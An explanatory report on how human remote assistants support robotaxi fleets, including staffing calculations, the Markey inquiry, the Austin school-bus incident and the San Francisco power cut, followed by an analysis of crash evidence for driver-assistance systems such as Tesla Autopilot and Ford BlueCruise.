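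## Remote assistance for many vehicles

A remote assistant only advises the automated driving system (ADS), so one person can help many vehicles in turn, whereas a remote driver can drive only one at a time. Waymo, in *Advice, not control* (2026), reported about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 vehicles. This ratio works only if the vehicles seldom need help and do not all need it at once.

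### One request from start to finish

The fullest public descriptions of the job are in letters that seven US companies wrote to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. The letters came from Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, and from May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox.

At Waymo, the ADS sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation. Software assigns the request to an available human assistant certified by Waymo for that kind of question. The assistant views the scene and answers, and the ADS decides whether to use the answer. The times below are invented, but the cyclist comes from a real case that Waymo describes.

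| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The ADS finds cones across its lane, slows down and sends a request |
| 0.2 s | The request and the video reach the assistance centre |
| 2 s | A free assistant has the scene on her screen |
| 14 s | She has drawn a path around the cones and sends it |
| 14.2 s | The path reaches the car, but a cyclist is about to ride across it, so the ADS waits |
| 18 s | The cyclist has gone, and the ADS drives along the path |

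The assistant can then take a request from another car. Waymo says that its ADS often sends requests when it could safely continue without help, and that it resolves most of them before a person responds. Some requests are trivial, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty.

Motional's ADS sends a proposed plan with its request. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's requests in 2022 and now account for about 6%, because the ADS has become better at driving around them. If the remaining requests are harder on average, the assistants are in the position Bainbridge described, left with the tasks that engineers could not automate.

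### Late answers and wrong answers

By the time an answer reaches the car, the scene that the assistant looked at is out of date by

video latency + time to assign and answer + command latency

Waymo's median one-way latency is 150 milliseconds for its US remote assistance centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. If assigning and answering a request takes 10 seconds, the answer is 10.3 seconds out of date when it comes from a US centre and 10.5 seconds, or about 2% more, when it comes from one abroad.

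That difference would matter in remote driving, but in remote assistance the ADS brakes and steers using its own sensors and avoids collisions without waiting for the assistant. Aurora requires its lorries to stay safe even if no assistant responds, for example by pulling off the motorway.

The 10 seconds the human takes matter more, since a pedestrian can walk about 14 metres in that time. The ADS must therefore check every answer against what its sensors detect when it acts. Zoox told the senator that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, even if the assistant had been looking at an outdated picture.

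This check should work well when the conflict is physical, such as a cyclist on the suggested path. It is much weaker when the ADS needs help interpreting a situation, such as whether a police officer is waving it through. The ADS requests help because it has no reliable answer of its own, so it has little to compare the assistant's answer with. A correct "yes" also becomes wrong if the officer raises a hand to stop the vehicle two seconds later, and the check will miss the change if the ADS cannot interpret the gesture.

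### The Markey inquiry

Senator Edward J. Markey sent his questions on 3 February 2026. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from his office, compares the replies and later correspondence with the companies.

| Company | One-way latency | Where the assistants work | Can a person move the vehicle directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Texas, Pennsylvania | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | Michigan | No |
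| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | Nevada | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | United States | No |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Texas, California | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Median 150 ms (US centres) or 250 ms (abroad) | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Only to prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | United States | No |

Tesla describes direct control as a last resort for moving a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to reach it. The operator can take over only at 2 mph or less. Latency affects this as it does any remote driving, but the speed limit keeps the effect small. Even at 10 mph, a total delay of 300 milliseconds adds only about 1.3 metres to the stopping distance. Waymo's tool is meant for moving a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used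 it only in training.

None of the seven companies disclosed how often people intervene. Markey argues that the public cannot judge how autonomous the vehicles are without this figure. Waymo replied that the figure is a trade secret, and that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of the ADS because most requests turn out not to need an answer. May Mobility objected that companies do not measure interventions in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead.

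The companies are right that raw counts of assistance requests can mislead, because a cautious ADS that requests confirmation at every roadworks would look worse than one that proceeds without it. That is a reason to publish a better figure, such as how often a vehicle could not continue until a person answered, but no company offered one.

Markey also criticised Waymo for employing about half its assistants in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not a US one. He regards this as a safety and security risk. Waymo says it trains them in local US road rules and recertifies all its assistants every six months. It reserves the most complex work, such as responding to collisions, for a team in the United States. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and confirmed that it followed the industry's own guide to remote assistance.

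Waymo argues that latency depends more on the route through the network than on distance, and points out that its two US centres have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office correctly replies that Waymo's latency is still two-thirds higher overseas than domestically, but the difference is a tenth of a second in an exchange that takes several seconds. The office also cites the 2019 experiment by Neumeier and colleagues on remote driving, but concedes that nobody has established what latency is dangerous for remote assistance. The time until a person answers would be more informative, but Waymo gave only an average of "a matter of seconds", with no worst case.

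The office also argues that vehicles which pull over when they lose their connection must depend on it. They do need it to finish some trips. But pulling over is not evidence that they need a person to avoid a crash, because level 4 by definition requires a vehicle to stop safely without help. The argument is stronger where there is no safe place to stop.

According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, to investigate these practices and is working on legislation.

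### The school bus in Austin

Every company assured Markey that its ADS would reject dangerous advice. His office doubts this because of an incident in Austin, Texas. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so state law required approaching drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to do so. Three other cars then drove past the bus.

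The Waymo car sent an assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed it, but nobody crashed.

The ADS had stopped correctly and sent a sensible query to the remote assistant, but it then acted on a wrong answer. Markey's office asks whether the assistant had an outdated picture or lacked a US licence. An outdated picture seems unlikely, because the bus was already loading when the car stopped and its arms were still out when the car left. The assistant's location suggests that Waymo's overseas licensing policy was not the cause either, though the NTSB does not mention a licence. The incident shows that a person's advice can make the ADS do worse than if it had stayed where it was.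 It does not show that the ADS did worse than people, because five human drivers with a direct view of the same bus also passed it illegally.

The NTSB's March account is preliminary and gives no probable cause. The incident was one of several. Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to correct software that could let them pass stopped school buses, and said it had updated them all by November. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA is examining happened after that. On 9 November 2026, the regulator opened a recall query to assess whether the update was adequate. New software can change when the ADS requests remote assistance and how it uses the response, but it cannot guarantee that the remote assistant interprets the video correctly.

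### How many vehicles one person can serve

Roboticists estimate the number of machines that one person can handle with a measure called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run without a person's help, and interaction time is how long the person then spends helping it. The formula adds one to count the vehicle that the person is currently helping.

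Request rates are not public, so this example assumes that each car needs help once an hour and that each answer takes an assistant 20 seconds. The neglect time is then 3,580 seconds, and fan-out is 3,580/20 + 1, or 180. At 180 cars per assistant, a fleet of 3,000 cars would keep about 17 assistants busy.

Interaction time depends partly on how the assistant gives advice. In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml had 18 people resolve six filmed traffic situations with each of three methods: labelling an obstacle as free to pass, stationary or moving; drawing a path with a pen; and tapping a series of waypoints on the road.

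| Method | Average interaction time | Workload (NASA-TLX, 1 to 21) | Assistants needed for 3,000 requests an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling the obstacle | 28 s | 5.0 | 23 |
| Drawing a path | 34 s | 6.9 | 28 |
| Tapping waypoints | 36 s | 6.2 | 30 |

The last column applies the fan-out calculation to the paper's times. The time differences were not statistically significant, so the staff savings are uncertain. People got faster with practice. Waypoints were the least popular method. The paper's summary reports no significant difference in workload, but its detailed results show that overall workload was significantly lower for labelling than for the other two methods.

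Nick and colleagues did not report whether the answers were right. This is a serious gap because the quickest and easiest method was a choice between categories, much like the yes-or-no question in Austin. The ADS can check a drawn path against its sensors, but it has little way to check a category label.

### Why a team needs spare people

Fan-out is an average, and real requests sometimes arrive together. Call centres deal with this using the Erlang C formula, which gives the probability P that a caller has to wait. Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, applied it to remote operators. The average wait over all requests is

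W = P / (μ(m − a))

where m is the number of assistants and μ is the number of requests that one assistant can answer in an hour. The load, a, is the total number of requests an hour divided by μ. With 20-second answers, μ is 180, and 3,000 requests an hour give a load of 16.7.

| Assistants on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 91% | 54 s |
| 18 | 67% | 10 s |
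| 20 | 34% | 2 s |
| 25 | 4% | 0.1 s |

Seventeen operators can barely handle the work, and cars would wait almost a minute on average. Adding eight more nearly eliminates the wait. A large team needs relatively little spare capacity, because random peaks in demand from some vehicles coincide with lulls from others. For a hypothetical automated fleet covering all US driving, Goodall found that tightening the permitted failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion per hour required only 6.3% more operators.

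That result assumes that vehicles need help independently of one another. If something makes every car request help five times as often, the 3,000 cars send 15,000 requests an hour, enough to keep about 83 assistants busy. A team of 70 can answer only 12,600 an hour, so the backlog at first grows by 40 requests a minute. Growth then slows because waiting cars send no new requests. If each car sends its next request 12 minutes after its last one is answered, the backlog levels off at about 410 cars, each waiting roughly two minutes.

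Goodall also simulated an emergency by adding a million vehicles to the night-time peak. 57% of requests had to wait, for an average of about eight seconds. But he kept each vehicle's request rate at its usual level. In an emergency that rate may rise sharply, which is much harder to staff for.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes they also send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer.

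Waymo (2026) explained what went wrong in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. Signals began to fail at around noon, but the cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers took longer, leaving some cars stationary at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and after the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo says the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion. The figure in the filing counts stops, and some cars must have stopped more than once, although SFCTA, the county's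 transportation authority, wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and that others got in the way of firefighters at two fires. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes it missed many more because its staff were busy with the emergency. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, so stopping new trips did not quickly clear the streets.

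The queueing explanation fits these events in outline, since a shared cause produced a burst of requests and answers slowed down, but it fits the numbers less well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If each crossing had needed one 20-second answer, the total would have been 39 hours of work. Even if all the requests had arrived within a single hour, they would have occupied 39 assistants. Routine requests would have occupied another 17, leaving 14 of the 70 free.

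The example must therefore differ from what happened. Answers may have taken longer than 20 seconds, or cars may have sent more than one request at the same junction. Waymo's figure of 70 assistants dates from February, and fewer may have been on duty in December or certified for this type of request. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined at a city hearing in March to give its ratio of assistants to vehicles.

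Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. An assistant who answers requests one at a time from a shared pool may not see that a car cannot move until the one in front does. Even a quick answer will then leave the car stuck, and it may soon send another request.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be the company's operational management rather than the cars' software. This seems broadly right, though the software determined how often the cars requested assistance. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that another specialist, Missy Cummings, saw the episode as a reason to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

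Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. Reducing demand makes sense because it takes effect at once, while calling in extra staff takes time. In the fivefold example, halving the requests would cut the number of busy assistants from 83 to 42. However, the cars would cross more junctions with dark signals without confirmation from an assistant.

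### Watching vehicles between requests

Waymo's assistants do not watch the cars between requests. If the ADS fails to recognise a problem, it sends no request, and the assistants have no reason to look. A company could have people monitor the fleet continuously to catch such problems, but each person could then handle far fewer vehicles.

Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, tested how many vehicles one person can monitor remotely. Earlier estimates ranged from two to 12, partly because researchers had mixed the job of watching vehicles with that of helping them. Their 24 participants only watched, and passed any vehicle they thought was stuck to an imaginary colleague. Each participant monitored three, five, seven and nine simulated vehicles on one large screen, in separate 15-minute sessions.

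The operators monitored best with five to seven vehicles, and their situation awareness was highest with five. They could cope with nine for a while without a significant decline. With only three, they tended to micromanage and called for help that the vehicles did not need. Underload can make a driver drowsy, but here it led operators to do unnecessary work.

If each person monitored five to seven vehicles, a fleet of 3,000 would need 429 to 600 people on duty, compared with Waymo's 70. Even this estimate is probably optimistic, because fifteen minutes is too short to show much of the decline in vigilance seen in longer experiments, and each vehicle presented a possible problem about once every 10 minutes, far more often than a good ADS would.

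*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) further analysed the same experiment to find what made people intervene. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely people were to intervene, whether or not it needed help (a correlation of 0.83). More than half of the unnecessary interventions came while vehicles were picking up or dropping off passengers. The vehicles' messages had the strongest influence. People intervened 92% of the time when a vehicle requested help, and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not.

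The screen normally turned a vehicle's border amber after it had been stationary for 10 seconds. Bogg and Birrell expected people to miss problems without this alert, but people intervened more often when it was removed. They suggest that the alert reassured people that the vehicle knew it had stopped, but it also made them less likely to step in when help might have been needed. They removed the alert only in a vehicle's last event of the trial, which makes it harder to separate the effect of removing it from that of time.

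People who follow a vehicle's messages this closely provide limited protection when an ADS wrongly reports that all is well. Monitoring would help most if the screen also showed them independent evidence, such as video from inside the vehicle, which some participants asked for. However, operators in the study found too many messages distracting, according to Coventry University, where Bogg and Birrell work.

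### Rules on staffing, location and response time

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Markey's office, but individual companies' permits may include conditions. Zoox, for example, operates under an NHTSA exemption that allows remote guidance and sets requirements for training and reporting.

A 2020 review by Goodall found that five US states had laws or regulations on remote operation. Only Florida required remote operators to be in the United States and to hold a US licence. California, Alabama, Vermont and Utah required a valid licence but did not specify where it had to be issued. Several of these rules concerned people who could drive the vehicle, so they did not clearly cover an assistant who only gives advice. California now also has a law, AB 1777, on how companies must deal with first responders, including orders to keep vehicles away from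 emergency scenes.

Germany instead requires level 4 vehicles to have a technical supervisor, a person who can approve or disable particular manoeuvres and may work from a control centre. In Britain, the national standards body has published guides to the technical side of remote operation (2024) and to its human factors (2025), but they are not law.

Without detailed rules, US companies set their own working conditions for remote assistants. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility's assistants work less than eight hours and must take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla requires two 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch in a shift with 7.5 hours of active work. No published evidence shows which of these schedules keeps assistants accurate.

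San Francisco wants California's regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises with city agencies, and disclosure of where and for how long vehicles stop. Waymo told the commission that the power cut had raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules, because the company had already made improvements. The ambulance delay makes this hard to accept, since the city could not check beforehand whether Waymo could cope.

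A fixed ratio of assistants to vehicles would be easy to enforce, but it would ignore how often vehicles need help. One assistant can easily cover 43 cars if each needs help once an hour, but not if each needs it every five minutes. A limit on response time would be better, for example that 99% of stationary vehicles get an answer within 30 seconds, including during a simulated power cut. Accuracy would have to be measured too, or companies could meet the limit by rushing their assistants into more mistakes like the one in Austin.

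## Crash records of vehicles a human must supervise

Crash records could show whether supervised cars crash more often than other cars, which experiments on attention cannot do. The records are easy to misread, though, because drivers choose where and when to use a level 2 system.

### How motorway driving flatters a system

Drivers use level 2 systems mainly on motorways, which have no junctions and few pedestrians. US interstates accounted for 26% of all miles driven in 2021 but only 10% of the crashes (Cicchino, 2024, *Convenience or safety system?*).

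Suppose a fleet covers a billion miles and has 2,000 crashes, split between interstates and other roads in those proportions. Suppose also that drivers use a level 2 system for half their interstate miles and that it has no effect on safety.

| Driving | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstates, system on | 130 million | 100 | 0.77 |
| Interstates, system off | 130 million | 100 | 0.77 |
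| Other roads, system off | 740 million | 1,800 | 2.43 |
| All roads, system off | 870 million | 1,900 | 2.18 |

The manufacturer could truthfully say that cars crash 65% less often per mile with the system on than with it off. Even if the system increased interstate crashes by 50%, the same comparison would show a 47% reduction.

Comparing only motorway miles removes this error but leaves others. Cars with a level 2 system tend to be newer and to have better headlights and emergency braking. People who pay extra for the system may drive differently from those who don't. Even on motorways, drivers use these systems less on bends, where cars are more likely to run off the road, so the miles driven with the system on are easier.

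Researchers usually know which cars have a system but not when it was on. In one trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist that Cicchino cites, drivers used it for 8% to 20% of their motorway miles on average, depending on the version, and individuals ranged from 0.2% to 65%. If drivers have the system on for a share u of the relevant driving, and it multiplies the crash rate by r while it is on, the crash rate of equipped cars relative to other cars is

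R = 1 − u + ur

If u is 0.2, R is 0.9 for a system that halves the crash rate and 1.1 for one that raises it by half. Even effects this large would change the crash rate of equipped cars by only 10%, which is hard to distinguish from chance or from the effect of better headlights.

### The Nissan and BMW studies

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS, analyses insurance claims. HLDI (2019) reported early evidence that Nissan's level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, was preventing crashes, but its 2021 studies of Nissan and BMW cars did not confirm this.

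In the later results that IIHS (2024) summarises, claims for damage to other people's property were 8% lower for Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking than for Rogues without them. Adaptive cruise control and ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction. For BMWs and Minis, the reduction was 13% with warning and emergency braking and 25% with adaptive cruise control as well, but BMW's level 2 system brought no significant further reduction. The increase from 13% to 25% may not be due to cruise control, because Cicchino found that BMW fitted the cars that had adaptive cruise control with a more capable emergency braking system, which used a camera as well as radar.

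Insurance claims don't record the type of road, so scrapes in car parks could hide a benefit on motorways. Cicchino therefore looked at police-reported crashes in 17 states between 2013 and 2022, involving Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017. She counted only crashes in which the study car rear-ended the car in front and crashes in which a car drifted out of its lane. She estimated mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for state, model year and the driver's age and sex.

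She also repeated the analysis on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use these systems, so a real benefit from level 2 should mostly disappear. The table compares cars that had level 2 with cars that had only the corresponding emergency features. A ratio of 0.74 means 26% fewer crashes per mile, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Cars and crash type | Motorways | Roads of 35 mph or less |
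|---|---|---|
| Rogue, rear-end | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Rogue, lane departure | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW and Mini, lane departure | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

Cars with ProPILOT Assist had about a quarter fewer of these crashes on motorways, but they did at least as well on slow roads, so something else about the cars or their owners probably explains much of the difference. Headlights may be part of the explanation, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones and the gap in lane departures was widest after dark. But headlights are unlikely to explain all of it, because IIHS estimates that the better ones prevent about 15% of single-vehicle crashes at night, while lane departures on motorways after dark were 43% less frequent in the cars with level 2.

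The slow-road check has its own weakness because Cicchino knew only each group's total mileage, not how it was split between motorways and other roads. Suppose owners with ProPILOT Assist drove 40% of their miles on motorways instead of 26%. Even if the system had no effect, their crashes per total mile would fall by about 19% on other roads and rise by about half on motorways. The check would then be misleading, and the system's true benefit on motorways would be larger than the table shows.

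The BMW result doesn't rule out much either. If drivers had the system on for a fifth of their motorway driving, the interval from 0.68 to 1.17 would be compatible with anything from no crashes while it was on to 85% more than usual. Cicchino concludes that there is no convincing evidence that level 2 prevents crashes, and that people should regard it as a convenience. This is a fair reading, but it doesn't show that level 2 has no effect. The cars were also early designs that required hands on the wheel.

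There is less research on hands-free systems. Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System*, compared the crash records of Cadillacs with and without Super Cruise, all well equipped with emergency features. General Motors funded the study, and its researchers worked on it with researchers from the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute. They found no evidence of a difference, but only 18 of the 276 crashes involved a car with Super Cruise.

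Eight of those were crashes of a relevant kind, and Super Cruise had been on around the time of one. Drivers used it for about 18% of their miles on suitable roads, so 1.4 of the eight would be expected to happen with it on if it had no effect on crash risk. Even a count of zero would have occurred by chance about one time in five.

People now drive enough miles with these systems on to allow a useful crash comparison. GM says its customers drove nearly half a billion miles with Super Cruise on in the year to April 2026. At the interstate crash rate in the example above, ordinary cars would have about 380 crashes over that distance. Comparing the actual number of crashes with that of similar cars on the same roads would be far more informative than any of these studies.

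### Automatic emergency braking

The evidence for automatic emergency braking is much stronger. UMTRI (2026) matched equipment records for about 12 million General Motors vehicles, from model years 2020 to 2024, to more than 700,000 police-reported crashes in 18 states. The researchers did not need to know how far anyone had driven. They compared crashes that a feature should prevent with crashes that it should not affect, such as being hit from behind, which stand in for time spent in traffic. The measure is

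(relevant crashes / control crashes, with the feature) ÷ (relevant crashes / control crashes, without it)

Suppose cars without emergency braking run into the car in front 100 times for every 100 times another car hits them from behind, and cars with it do so 43 times. The ratio is then 0.43, a reduction of 57%.

| Feature | Crashes with injuries | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Hitting the vehicle in front | 57% |
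| Front pedestrian braking | Hitting a pedestrian | 35% |
| Lane keep assist | Single vehicle leaving the road | 14% |

General Motors is also a partner in this research, but independent studies have found similar results. In Cicchino's study, emergency braking with collision warning was associated with 49% fewer rear-end crashes on motorways, which is close to other US estimates covering many manufacturers.

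HLDI's newest study covers Mazdas from 2015 to 2023. CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026) reports that the bundled crash avoidance features cut claims by up to 39%, but the average claim became more expensive, partly because sensors are expensive to replace. According to Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026), the simplest bundle had only emergency braking, while the most advanced also had pedestrian detection, lane departure features and adaptive cruise control. The 39% figure therefore does not measure the effect of emergency braking alone.

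Automatic emergency braking does not change the driver's job. Most people leave it on all the time, which makes its effect easier to measure. A level 2 system gives the driver an opportunity to stop watching the road, and any safety benefit has to outweigh the added risk.

Level 2 cars almost always have emergency braking as well, so anyone who compares crash rates carelessly will attribute the effect of emergency braking to Level 2 automation. Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer rear-end crashes on motorways than Rogues with neither feature, but Rogues with emergency braking alone had most of the same reduction.

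### Tesla's own figures

Tesla publishes far more favourable numbers. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot in use and one per 993,000 miles driven without it. It put the US average at one per 702,000 miles. Taken at face value, these figures mean that Autopilot cuts a Tesla's crash rate by 84%.

The main objection to the comparison in the fleet example concerns road type. Earlier Tesla figures showed cars on Autopilot crashing 43% less often than cars with only the emergency features active. A 2024 reanalysis by Goodall, cited by Cicchino, adjusted for the greater share of motorway driving on Autopilot and found a difference of 10%.

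Gaps in Tesla's crash data also complicate the comparison with other cars. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla mostly receives data only on crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat-belt tensioner. Airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that US police report. Counting only airbag crashes for one group of cars and all police-reported crashes for an equally safe group would make the first look more than five times as safe. How much this affects Tesla's US average depends on which crashes the company included in it. The problem matters less when comparing Teslas on and off Autopilot, since the same threshold applies to both.

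Tesla says that it counts a crash against Autopilot if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact. Fortune (2022) reported that in crashes at emergency scenes, Autopilot had switched off less than a second before impact, on average. Such late switch-offs therefore do not explain Autopilot's favourable crash rate, although critics sometimes suggest that they keep crashes off its record.

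Tesla's figures don't show whether Autopilot makes driving safer or more dangerous. Tesla could answer most of the objections by publishing its crash counts and miles driven by road type.

### What NHTSA found in the Autopilot crashes

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas had run into emergency vehicles, and closed the case in April 2024. According to its closing summary, its staff reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, mostly because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. The other 467 fell into three groups.

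| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| The driver apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident | 111 |

Thirteen of the 211 frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. For 109 of the 211, investigators were able to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

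| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

At 110 km/h, a driver who can see a stationary hazard five seconds ahead has about three seconds to react and still stop in time. More than half the drivers had at least five seconds, but few used that time to respond. The car's data showed the driver's response in 135 incidents. The driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82% of them, and steered that late or not at all in 78%.

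Many of these drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required. NHTSA concluded that they had passed the car's checks without being engaged in driving, and that Autopilot monitored drivers weakly and had unusually few limits on where it could be used. NHTSA also found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024).

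Other crashes followed accidental cancellations, in which a driver turned the wheel a little too firmly and switched off the automatic steering while the cruise control kept the car moving. The car was then at level 1, but the driver apparently thought it was still at level 2. Investigators studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened within five seconds.

NHTSA's investigation is strong evidence of how supervision fails, but weak evidence of how often it does. It doesn't give a crash rate, because the sample excludes drivers who saw the hazard and braked in time. Inattentive people in ordinary cars also hit things they could have seen, and NHTSA had no matching set of manual crashes in which it had timed the hazards in the same way. It didn't need that comparison to make its case, because a design can be defective for allowing foreseeable misuse even if the average driver is no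 worse off.

### The recall and Full Self-Driving

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's controls and warnings through a software update. By January 2026 it had updated 98.8% of them (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2026). At least 20 cars crashed after getting the update (Hawkins, *Tesla vehicles kept crashing even after the Autopilot software updates, NHTSA says*). The completion rate doesn't show whether the update worked, and the crash count alone shows little because some crashes would be expected even if the update worked well. NHTSA opened a separate inquiry, called a recall query, to assess whether the remedy was adequate.

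The regulator has since turned to Full Self-Driving (FSD), another level 2 system, which Tesla now sells with the word "Supervised" in its name. One inquiry concerns sun glare, dust and other conditions that obscure the cameras' view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system did not detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or did not warn the driver until just before impact. When the system fails silently like this, the supervisor has to notice the hazard without a timely warning, and may not see well either.

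Tesla concluded that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. It also told NHTSA that limits in its data had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, so there may have been more. In March 2026 the regulator upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a stage that typically comes before a recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). NHTSA (2026) said it would examine six more recent incidents as part of that analysis.

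In October 2025, NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2.88 million cars, into traffic violations such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. It then had 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injured people, according to Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle.

NHTSA does not always find a defect. In 2026 it closed its inquiry into the remote parking feature because the incidents were infrequent and minor. It also closed an inquiry into sudden, unnecessary braking. Reports of such braking had fallen from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025, and in the episodes NHTSA examined, the following vehicle never came close enough to collide (NHTSA, 2026).

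First accounts of a crash can be wrong about whether the human or the system was driving. In June, the Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reported that a Tesla, said to be using driver assistance, had hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. NHTSA had by then opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes since 2016. In July, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reported a crash in which the driver had overridden the system. Such a crash could still enter the federal database, because manufacturers must report serious crashes if a level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

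### The BlueCruise deaths

The most detailed account of failed supervision comes from two crashes in which a 2022 Mustang Mach-E using Ford's hands-free BlueCruise hit a stationary car at night. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports what the cars recorded.

| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
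| Speed and limit | 75 mph in a 70 mph zone | 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone |
| What the Ford driver was doing | Looking at the navigation screen | Driving after drinking, and probably using a phone |
| Braking or steering to avoid the crash | None, by driver or car | None, by driver or car |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |
| Ford driver's injuries | Minor | Minor |

In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver glanced at the road three times, for a total of at most 0.4 seconds. The car's monitor still rated him as attentive. It gave a warning only after he had looked away for five continuous seconds, and any forward glance of 0.2 seconds restarted the five-second count. In Philadelphia, the monitor could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one watching a phone held up in the same line of sight.

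Above 65 mph, the car's adaptive cruise control deliberately ignored any vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford designed it this way because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car at long range, and braking hard for nothing endangers the traffic behind. The emergency brake did not have this speed cut-off, but it required more certainty than the sensors could provide at that speed in the dark. The owner's manual did not mention that the cruise control would ignore stopped vehicles above 65 mph, so even a careful reader would not have known to watch for them in particular.

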